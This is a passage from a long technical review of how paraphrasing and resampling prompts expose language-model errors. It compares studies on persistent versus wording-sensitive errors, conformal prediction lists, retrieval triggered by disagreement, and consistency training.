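On GSM8K, an answer that the majority contradicted was about seven times as likely to be wrong as an average answer. Still, more of the contradicted answers were right than wrong, and taking the majority answer did not correct the other 45 errors. On SimpleQA, contradicted answers were slightly less likely than average to be wrong.

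These counts are based on grades, but a detector compares the answers themselves. If a model gives a person's birth year as 1912, then 1915, then 1921, and all three are wrong, the grade never changes, but a detector would flag the disagreement. This matters most on SimpleQA, where models often answer incorrectly and there are many possible wrong answers, so the table probably understates what a detector could find there.

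The same problem affects a result for GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA. Its answers to paraphrased questions received mixed grades for 44.2% of the questions it originally got right, but for only 22.6% of the others. The model declined to answer few questions, so most of the others were errors. For a yes-or-no warning, AUROC is 50% plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers flagged. Mixed grades would therefore have an AUROC of about 39%, which is worse than guessing. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, where mixed grades flagged 54.2% of wrong answers and 22.7% of right ones, the same calculation gives 66%.

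The October paper reports a similar contrast across its models. The table gives the median model's results. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

| Question set | Wrong originals with at least one right paraphrase | Right originals with at least one wrong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64% | 18% |
| BFCL | 35% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 65% |

A change in correctness is a useful warning on GSM8K, a weak one on BFCL and no warning on TruthfulQA. Part of the difference may come from how often models are right. The median model got 94% of the GSM8K problems right in the original wording, so a wrong answer was often an exception that rewording could correct. On TruthfulQA it got 49% right, and many of its right answers were as likely to change with rewording as its wrong ones.

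The available evidence on padding is about uncertainty rather than error. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured how uncertain GPT-5.4 was about each question without padding, using s(1 − s), where s is the share of right answers. This measure is highest when the model is right half the time. It correlated at 0.66 with the squared size of the change after padding, but the correlation fell to 0.21 when they used separate answers for the two measurements, so that the same random variation could not affect both. With so few answers per question, even a perfect relationship would have shown a correlation of only about 0.43.

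Padding was more likely to change the results on questions where repeated answers already varied. This uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change, so padding was about as likely to help as to hurt on those questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang did not test whether padding can detect errors that resampling misses.

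## Which errors change with the wording and which do not

Rewording a prompt is worth the extra work only if it exposes wrong answers that repeating the prompt would miss. A wrong answer may or may not change when the model gets the same prompt again, and may or may not change when the prompt is reworded, so there are four combinations.

| | Changes when reworded | Stays the same when reworded |
|---|---|---|
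| Stays the same when repeated | Only rewording exposes the error | Neither test exposes the error |
| Varies when repeated | Both tests expose the error | Only resampling exposes the error |

Errors that change with the wording are in the left column, and errors that persist are in the right. GPT-3.5's claim that 3691 is not prime belongs in the top left cell, the only one where rewording the prompt adds information.

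How many errors fall in the bottom right cell depends on the temperature used for the paraphrases. Suppose a model sampled at temperature 1 gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time under every wording. At temperature 0, it gives that answer to every paraphrase, while repeated sampling at temperature 1 also produces other answers. If the tester samples the answers to the paraphrases at temperature 1 as well, they vary too, and the cell is nearly empty.

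### Errors that repetition misses

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions from the SQuAD reading comprehension dataset ten times each. For about 12% of the model's wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical.

Other studies find larger shares with looser tests. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers to each question from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA (questions about less famous people and works). It counted an error when none of the three answers contained the correct one, and called the error repeated if at least two of the answers agreed. Two of its four models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The table shows the share of errors that were repeated,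 with the range across the three question sets. In the first column, answers agree if they share enough words, and in the second, only if each entails the other.

| Model | Repeated, by shared words | Repeated, by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |

Agreement between two answers out of three is weak evidence of stability. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it has a 65% chance of giving it at least twice in three tries, but only a 0.6% chance of giving it ten times in a row. That difference could explain much of the gap between these figures and the 12%. Some of the repeated "errors" are refusals. For example, Llama 3.1 8B replied three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion.

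Resampling is very poor at detecting repeated errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* defines them more strictly, as wrong answers that keep the same meaning across 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 36% to 54% on these errors and 82% to 92% on the others. Scores below 50% are expected. For example, if every repeated error and 80% of right answers have zero entropy, the errors tie with those right answers and look more reliable than the other 20%, so the AUROC would be 40%.

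Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because the same agreement is used both to sort the errors and to score them. Darshan and colleagues therefore split 18 LLaDA samples per question, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. Errors that varied were still easier to detect than those that did not on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only barely on PopQA.

All three studies keep the wording fixed and vary only the sampling, so they measure the top row of the table as a whole and can't show how many of the errors in that row a paraphrase would expose.

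### Errors that another wording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, measured something close to the columns. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, varying both the wording and the conditions. Each question had up to 30 paraphrases, which they combined with several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five decoding settings with temperatures from 0 to 0.7. They sorted the questions that a model got wrong in the original wording into three types:

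- A "semantic illusion" is an error that at least one of these conditions corrects.
- A "confabulation" is an error where the model gives a definite wrong answer under every condition.
- "Expressed uncertainty" means that no condition gives the right answer and the model admits doubt under at least one.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

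The next table gives the shares with ten variants per question. In the second row, one of the instructions tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

| Instructions | Corrected by some condition | Always wrong | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With permission to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The paper pools these shares over both models. The only figure it reports for each model separately is how often the right answer appeared for errors that at least one condition corrected. The median was 17% of variants for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If variants succeed independently at those rates, five paraphrases would produce at least one right answer 61% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama, but a majority vote would usually still be wrong.

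The 62% may include errors that were corrected for reasons other than wording. Changes in temperature or instructions may have produced some of the corrections, although Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time across decoding settings. An error also counts as corrected if just one answer is right, which can happen by chance. A model whose guesses each have a 5% chance of being right will get at least one right answer 40% of the time with ten wordings and 79% of the time with thirty. For questions with few plausible answers, a correction may therefore be a lucky guess, though Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign that the knowledge is accessible.

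The "always wrong" group includes errors where the model gives a different wrong answer to each paraphrase. A detector that compares answers would flag those. Only some of the 36% are therefore persistent errors, meaning that the model repeats one wrong answer.

This may be why existing detectors missed "always wrong" errors about as often as errors that some condition corrected. Seven uncertainty-based methods, given only the original prompt, missed an average of 34% of the first group and 36% of the second. The miss rate was clearly higher only for errors that the model kept making even when it could answer "I don't know". The methods missed half of those, although results varied widely between methods.

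### Shuffled options, shuffled examples and paraphrases

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions and recorded which option each model scored as most likely. They did not sample answers at random, so any change in a model's choice came from the change in the prompt.

The change differed by question set. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, the answer options appeared in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, the six worked examples at the start of the prompt appeared in 50 different orders. Wiki-FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, was the only set with paraphrased text. It used ten paraphrases per passage, with no filter to check that they kept the original meaning.

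When the answer options in Med-HALT were reordered, 10 of the 16 models changed their choice at least once on more than half of the questions, although the order hardly affected average accuracy. A model that tends to choose whichever option comes first will change its answer when the options move, even if the wording of the question stays the same, so this result doesn't show that half the answers depend on the wording.

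These figures also give a minimum for the share of errors that persist in every order. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer to 69.0% of the Med-HALT questions in all 20 orders. Its average accuracy was 34.6%, so it was right every time on at most 34.6% of the questions. It therefore chose the same wrong option every time on at least 34.4%. Since it was wrong on 65.4% of questions in an average order, at least 53% of its errors never changed. The table applies the same calculation to two models and all three sets.

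| Set and model | Accuracy | Choice changed at least once | Errors that never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | at least 67% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 72% |
| Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | at least 7% |
| Med-HALT, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 53% |
| Wiki-FACTOR, Llama 2 13B Chat | 50.3% | 47.1% | at least 5% |
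| Wiki-FACTOR, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.4% | 42.3% | at least 18% |

The two models are almost equally accurate on Med-HALT, but one changes its choice about twice as often as the other. The share of persistent errors therefore depends on the model as well as the questions. The minimums for Wiki-FACTOR are low, so the actual values could fall within a wide range. Some of the changes there may also come from paraphrases that altered the meaning.

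### How large each group is

No published study seems to have sorted the same set of wrong answers both ways. The row and column totals come from different experiments, so they give only rough limits on the four cells.

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both kinds of study. By the entailment test of Darshan and colleagues, 41% of its TriviaQA errors were repeated. Kim and colleagues found that some condition corrected 62% of errors, pooled over this model and Gemma. If both figures held for the same errors, the cells would have to lie within these ranges:

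| | Changes when reworded | Stays the same when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same when repeated | 3–41% | 0–38% |
| Varies when repeated | 21–59% | 0–38% |

So rewording might add almost nothing to resampling, or it might expose every error that resampling misses. If stability under resampling and stability under rewording were unrelated, the top left cell would hold about 25% of errors (0.41 × 0.62). They are probably related, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is less likely to change that answer in either case, so the true share is likely lower. Under the stricter test of Li and colleagues, which requires all ten outputs to be identical, the cell could hold at most 12%.

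*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* offers the closest thing to direct evidence that the top left cell isn't empty. It starts with questions that a model answers correctly every time when asked plainly, then adds text before them. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a test that they only need to pass. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors were above the threshold for high certainty.

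Many of these errors also depended on which introduction preceded the question. Of the questions that a model got wrong with at least one of the two introductions, it got only 30% to 50% wrong with both. But the study selected questions that the models could answer, so it can't show what share of all errors depend on the introduction. The second introduction is also somewhat relevant to the questions, since it presents the student who answers as the weaker of the two and encourages guessing.

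### Why a learned misconception should persist

During the US civil rights movement, Claudette Colvin refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger nine months before Rosa Parks did. On the TruthfulQA question about who was first, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chooses Parks, whatever the order of the examples. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model learned the popular version of the story, which is far more common online.

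If so, rewording the question should make little difference. Many texts tell the popular version in different words, so the model learns to link Parks with almost any way of asking. Each wording has its own probability distribution, but all of them peak at the same false answer, and the variation between phrasings is close to zero. An obscure fact that appears in only a few training texts leaves no such link, so the model's guess can change with the prompt. The medical questions on which Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer were often about numbers. When asked how many lobes form a permanent tooth, it chose 1, 2, 3 and 4 in different orders of the options.

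The high share of persistent errors on TruthfulQA fits this account, since the benchmark was designed to elicit common misconceptions. But the explanations for individual errors come from web searches that Ganesh and colleagues did afterward, not from experiments on training data. Some of the errors are also debatable. The model listed Enrico Fermi among Americans who won the Nobel Prize for Physics, which is wrong according to the answer key, although Fermi became a US citizen. Some Med-HALT questions refer to an image that the model never receives, so it can give the same "wrong" answer every time without having learned anything false.

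Misconceptions probably explain only a minority of repeated errors on ordinary trivia. If popular myths were the main cause, models trained on similar web text should repeat the same errors. Yet *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Kim and colleagues also found that allowing "I don't know" as an answer cut the "always wrong" group from 36% to 4%, whereas a model that had firmly learned a falsehood would be unlikely to give that answer. Many of these errors look more like guesses that fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

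Whether an error counts as persistent also depends on which changes have been tried. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, the median model answered at least one paraphrase correctly for more than half of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally got wrong. Those models were newer and wrote their own answers, and the test reworded the questions instead of reordering the examples. Kim and colleagues point out that testing more variants can move an error out of the "always wrong" group but never back into it.

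Giving a model documents can make a persistent error sensitive to wording. Ganesh and colleagues describe a passage about a bar owner that Llama 3 8B Instruct usually continued with the wrong retirement year, 1992. They then added a program that searched for documents using each paraphrase. For some paraphrases, the program found a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model corrected its answer, but for others it did not. The chance that two paraphrases led to the same choice fell from 82% to 45%. A detector could then use the disagreement between paraphrases, though that disagreement would come from the search results.

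### Do detection scores follow consistency or correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues argue that existing detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time, which in practice means that about nine in ten versions get the same answer.

Their test works as follows.

1. They score every answer to the default prompt with four detection methods. Two use the probabilities of the answer options, one uses the model's hidden states, and one asks the model whether its answer is correct.
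2. For each of the 16 models, they average each score over the right answers and over the wrong ones, which gives 16 pairs of averages.
3. A Wilcoxon test checks whether the differences within the pairs are centered on zero.
4. They repeat the comparison with consistent and inconsistent answers in place of right and wrong ones.

Across four methods and three question sets, scores differed significantly at the 5% level between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. None of the four methods separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent. Three of the four did on each of the other two sets.

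The scores therefore follow consistency more closely than correctness, but the paper goes too far in concluding that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness." A p-value shows how reliably the averages differ across models, but not how well a score ranks individual answers, which AUROC would measure. It is also unclear why the p-values for correctness change with the consistency threshold, since the test as described does not use that threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the comparison covered only consistent answers, which would make correctness harder to detect.

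None of the four methods compares several sampled answers or rewords the prompt. The result is still relevant to rewording, because an agreement score measures consistency by design.

### Right answers that waver

Right answers can depend on the wording too. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct sometimes correctly chose "A hare is faster in real life", but it chose the tortoise when the examples in the prompt were in a different order. Ganesh and colleagues report that models had accuracies of 25% to 30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT but consistently gave the right answer to only about 15% to 20% of questions. By those figures, a third or more of the right answers were not consistent.

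They class both such answers and inconsistent wrong ones as "randomness" and recommend treating them with the same caution. That makes sense for someone choosing a model, since an answer that is right for one user may be wrong for another who words the question differently. The advice is less suited to checking whether a particular answer is true, because flagging a right answer is then a false alarm, even if the answer changes with the wording.

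Yu and colleagues trained a model to find paraphrases that turn right answers into wrong ones. They think such failures may mean that a model has a fact but can't produce it reliably, though they add that it is hard to establish directly what a model knows. Low certainty doesn't prove ignorance either, since *HACK* reports that many correct answers come with low certainty even when the model has the relevant knowledge.

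Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorizing the wording of public test questions can't fully explain why rewording changes models' answers. If it did, rewording should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones, but many answers change from wrong to right.

### Which errors count as hallucinations

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose using "hallucination" only for answers that change when the prompt is paraphrased. They class a stable wrong answer as bias or missing knowledge. Under this definition, GPT-3.5's answer about 3691 would be a hallucination, but the claim about Rosa Parks would not.

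The argument rests on dividing error into bias, which is a consistent deviation from the truth, and variance, which is scatter. The two need different remedies. More knowledge can correct a bias, while scatter may shrink without any new knowledge. The columns of the table at the start of this section match this division.

Flouro and Chadwick's definition of hallucination can favor a model that repeats a wrong answer. They asked for the largest planet in ten wordings. The original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and none appeared more than twice. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters, it answered "the sun" six times. By their definition, the smaller model hallucinates less on this question, even though the sun is not a planet. They acknowledge that stability is not correctness and warn against optimizing for stability alone.

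The evidence that compression makes answers more stable is also thin. It comes from one very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. In one test, average agreement across paraphrases rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. In a second test of the same two versions of the model, with 50 prompts per subject, agreement barely rose on arithmetic (29.6% to 31.6%) and fell on factual questions (44.0% to 23.2%). The fall means the factual answers became more scattered, although the paper describes it as a collapse onto stable wrong answers. Both authors work at SparseTech, which is developing the compression method and has a patent pending.

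Less varied answers can make errors harder to catch. Li and colleagues trained models to express the same answer in more varied ways. Wrong answers then varied more in meaning, while right answers mostly kept the same meaning. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on SQuAD, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 70.5% to as much as 75.9%.

Most researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that 40% used it for any factual error, 35% for confident errors, 21% for text unfaithful to a source, and 4% for contradictions within a single response. They themselves count every confident wrong answer as a hallucination, whether or not another wording corrects it, but don't count admissions of doubt.

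"Confabulation" is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no wording corrects, while Ganesh and colleagues note that other researchers use it for random errors, which is nearly the opposite. A detector that "catches most confabulations" could therefore be good at finding either the errors that rewording exposes or the ones it misses. The terms "wording-sensitive" and "persistent" avoid this problem because they describe only what happened in a test, not what information the model has stored. Limiting "hallucination" to unstable errors would also make rewording look like a better test than it is, because the stable errors it misses would not be counted.

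## Systems that act on disagreement between wordings

Disagreement between wordings reveals only some of a model's errors, but a system can use it to decide when to look for outside evidence or how many possible answers to show. Developers can also use it to find facts that a model recalls unreliably and train the model on them.

### Searching only when answers disagree

Looking up every answer takes time, and irrelevant search results can lead a model away from a right answer. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowen, an early system that searches the web only when answers conflict.

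1. GPT-3.5 reasons through the question and gives an initial answer.
2. It writes six equivalent questions at temperature 1 and answers each at temperature 0.
3. It translates the six questions into Chinese and answers them again in Chinese.
4. It compares each English question and answer with the Chinese version. A match counts as 1 and a conflict as 0, and the average is the first score.
5. A second model, Qwen-Max, answers the six English questions. Comparing its answers with GPT-3.5's gives the second score.
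6. Rowen adds the two scores, with a weight on the second. If the total is below a threshold, GPT-3.5 writes search queries for all six wordings, reads the results and revises its initial answer. Otherwise the initial answer stands.

Ding and colleagues tested Rowen on TruthfulQA, using a trained model to judge whether the answers were truthful, and on 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning. They also used SAC3 and SelfCheckGPT to decide when to search.

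| What triggers a search | TruthfulQA, truthful | TruthfulQA, searched | StrategyQA, right | StrategyQA, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-3.5 alone) | 47.9% | 0% | 61.4% | 0% |
| SAC3, one model | 51.0% | 24.5% | 65.5% | 24.0% |
| SAC3, two models | 52.2% | 20.8% | 67.0% | 24.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, combined version | 53.1% | 51.3% | 69.5% | 30.0% |
| Rowen | 59.3% | 23.0% | 75.6% | 20.0% |

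Rowen gained 11 to 14 points while running searches on fewer than a quarter of the questions. The comparison with the other triggers is less certain. SAC3's score of 65.5% would mean 327.5 right answers out of 500, so that test must have used a different number of questions. The paper's headline improvement of 16.74% on TruthfulQA is also a relative gain over a method that scored 50.8%. Rowen led the strongest competitor, a resampling method called LUQ, by about four points on TruthfulQA and five on StrategyQA.

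Most wrong answers probably never triggered a search. Ding and colleagues report that Rowen, after they tuned its settings, correctly classified 73% of StrategyQA answers as reliable or unreliable. If its initial answers were wrong as often as GPT-3.5's (38.6%), a search rate of 20% implies that Rowen flagged about 41% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives 33% and 12%.

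Rowen is also a poor test of rewording itself, because it never compares one wording with another. If GPT-3.5 answered yes to three wordings and no to the other three, and gave the same answer to each wording in Chinese, the first score would be perfect. Rowen also leaves the initial answer out of the comparison. The six wordings may help more during the search, since Rowen searches with all of them, and Ganesh and colleagues found that different paraphrases can lead to different documents.

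The method requires many extra model calls. The paper reports eight per TruthfulQA question, but it apparently counts parallel calls as one, because six wordings, each answered in English, in Chinese and by a second model, already require 18 answers.

### Lists of possible answers

A system can also respond to uncertainty by showing several answers. Conformal prediction builds lists of answers that include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

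Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The developer scores each question as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right option, then takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the list for a new question includes every option with a score of 0.8 or less, that is, a probability of at least 0.2.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the list contains the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces longer lists. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't show whether a particular list contains the right answer.

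*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, an October 2026 paper by Xin, Qiang and colleagues, scores each option over several wordings.

1. Qwen3 8B writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. The model under test reads each paraphrase together with the answer options, and the method records its final hidden state.
3. A small neural network converts each hidden state into a probability for every option. The researchers train it on questions with known answers and on paraphrases of those questions.
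4. An option's score is 1 minus its average probability over the six paraphrases. The original wording does not count.

Disagreement between wordings makes the list longer. If option A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1 under three paraphrases, and the reverse under the other three, both average 0.5 and pass a cutoff of 0.2. If a wrong option gets 0.95 under all six, the list contains only that wrong answer. Such persistent errors are covered by the guarantee, which allows 10% of lists to omit the correct answer, because the calibration questions include them too.

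### When a user words the question differently

The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. That is no longer true if the developer calibrates on original wordings and users then phrase their questions differently. Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under an assumption that they call distributional closedness:

T(· | x′) = T(· | x)

Here T(· | x) is the distribution of paraphrases that a program writes for question x, and x′ is any paraphrase in that distribution. The program must therefore produce the same mix of paraphrases whichever wording it starts from. The user's wording would then not affect the average score, which depends only on those paraphrases.

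Real paraphrasing programs are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. Paraphrases tend to stay close to their source, so a formal question and a casual one will usually produce different mixtures. The program also cannot restore a detail that the user's wording leaves out.

The paper calculates that, with m paraphrases, a violation can change the rate at which lists contain the right answer by up to mε. Here ε is the average total variation distance between the two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With six paraphrases, an ε of 5% lowers the guaranteed rate from 90% to 60%, and an ε of 15% lowers it to zero.

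The guarantee therefore survives a user's rewording only if the assumption holds, and Xin and colleagues say they have not shown that it does for an arbitrary outside rewriter. They tested the guarantee in practice with Qwen3 8B by calibrating on original questions and rewording the test questions. Averaged over three runs, the lists contained the right answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU and 87.6% to 93.1% on four other sets.

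On MMLU, the lists contained the right answer for 90% of the same questions in their original wording, so rewording made the lists miss it nearly 50% more often. In the paper's main results, the rate is 92.1% for what appears to be the same test with a single random seed, and the difference is unexplained.

The paraphrases contributed little to the method's main benefit, which is shorter lists. On reworded questions, lists based on the model's own probabilities for a single wording averaged 2.89 options. The small neural network cut this to 1.37 without any paraphrases, and training it on paraphrases and averaging over six of them reduced it only to 1.33. Averaging did make the lists more stable, with 16% fewer options differing between the lists for an original question and its reworded version. But averaging the model's own probabilities without the network made the lists less stable, and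 they contained the right answer only 86% of the time.

Writing and processing the paraphrases made the method 23 to 83 times slower than running the model once. The standard version also needs access to the model's hidden states.

### How much confidence scores change with the wording

Any system that compares a score with a threshold may act differently if the score changes with the wording. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten ways of estimating confidence, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed but gave ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".

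On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of the confidence scores was between 0.01 and 0.14, depending on the method and the question set. It was 0.01 to 0.02 for the model's stated confidence and 0.05 to 0.06 for the probability of the whole answer. The least stable method, a classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer, had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.14.

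Individual scores sometimes changed far more. On a question about which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 100% under five of them and 0% under the other five.

The averages may understate the problem for users, who also reword the question itself. Xia and colleagues counted only the 64% to 88% of instructions that led to the same answer as the default one. In another test, they reworded the request for a confidence score, using different scales and phrases such as "highly likely". The standard deviation of stated confidence rose from 0.014 to 0.087. They did not test how stable agreement scores are.

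A score can be stable without being informative. One of the ten methods estimates confidence from the question alone, so it gives every answer to that question the same score, right or wrong.

### Training on paraphrases that cause errors

Yu and colleagues trained Hallucination-R1 to paraphrase questions so that a model that had answered correctly would answer wrongly. Qwen2.5 3B supplied the answers during training, but the paraphrases also expose unstable facts in much stronger models. GPT-5 got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 26% of the SimpleQuestions items it had originally answered correctly, 18% on PopQA and 15% on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figure was 82% to 87%. These figures count only paraphrases that the equivalence filter accepted. Human reviewers accepted 83% of the paraphrases in a check on 100 TruthfulQA questions, close to the filter's 87.5%.

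Yu and colleagues then used the generator to produce training data. They took questions from the SimpleQuestions training set, generated several paraphrases of each, and paired every accepted paraphrase with the correct answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on these pairs and tested it on up to eight new paraphrases per question. PopQA supplied no training questions, so it tests whether the effect carries over to another dataset. The middle two rows of the table were calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

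| Result across the paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Some right, some wrong | 32.3% | 18.5% | 20.5% | 15.0% |
| None right | 61.7% | 64.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy on individual paraphrases | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |

Training nearly tripled the share of SimpleQuestions items the model answered correctly in every wording. Accuracy on individual paraphrases rose by only five points, so most of the change came from more consistent answers to questions the model already sometimes got right.

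The share of questions that got no right answer also rose, on both sets and with all four paraphrase generators tested. Some of that increase may come from losing lucky guesses.

Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. They do not compare it with fine-tuning on the original questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain required difficult paraphrases, or any paraphrases.

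### Does consistency training hide the remaining errors?

The effect depends partly on what the training rewards. Hallucination-R1's training data contains the right answers, so the model can become both more consistent and more accurate on those facts. Without known answers, a developer can reward only agreement. In the earlier example of five wordings, the model usually gave the same wrong answer to three of them. Training it to give its most common answer to every wording would spread that error to all five.

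Even training on right answers could make errors on other facts harder to detect, and the SimpleQuestions figures show part of this effect. Suppose a tester picks the answer to one paraphrase at random and flags it if any other paraphrase got a different answer. Before training, about 22% of wrong answers were to questions that the model got right in another wording, so the tester would flag them. After training, about 12% were.

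False alarms fell too. Before training, about 71% of right answers came from questions with mixed results, compared with 36% afterward. Whether the detector improved overall therefore depends on how much the model's wrong answers still vary on questions it never got right. The next table gives the AUROC of this simple flag in the two extreme cases. The values are approximate because the number of accepted paraphrases varied between questions.

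| Questions with no right answer | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model always repeats one wrong answer | 25% | 38% |
| The wrong answers always differ somewhere | 64% | 82% |

The reported accuracy figures don't show whether training improved the flag. It became more useful if the wrong answers stayed as varied as before, but its AUROC could have fallen from 64% to 38% if training made the model repeat the same wrong answers.

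Research on resampling suggests that a model's answers may sometimes vary too little for disagreement to reveal errors. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a model trained on human preferences. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group of similar answers, so their agreement could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A different grouping method raised the share to 79%. In a smaller test with longer answers, the share was 33.5% for the trained model and zero for its base model.

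*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of errors in instruction-trained models persisted across ten resamples. Among answers with a probability of at least 95%, agreement had an AUROC of 53.5% for Mistral 7B and 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The selection of such confident answers partly explains these low scores, because a model repeats them almost every time whether they are right or wrong. On the same answers, the entropy of the model's final token probabilities scored higher, at 68.6% and 73.2%.

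Neither study tested rewording, which training can affect differently. Using more wordings helped Cox and colleagues detect errors by the chat version of Llama 2 7B, so that model's extra training evidently left some useful variation in its responses to different wordings. Consistency training aims to remove that variation, so evidence from ordinary chat models can't show that rewording would still help detect errors afterward.

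Yu and colleagues do not report whether consistency training changes how often a model's wrong answers match across wordings or how well an agreement score ranks its errors. Researchers could measure both by giving the model the same unseen paraphrases before and after training.

If the wrong answers do become uniform, a second model may still help detect some of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that four kinds of detector had trouble catching errors that a model repeats across samples, but that a detector using a second model did better. Rowen's comparison with Qwen-Max could help for the same reason, if the two models don't share the error.
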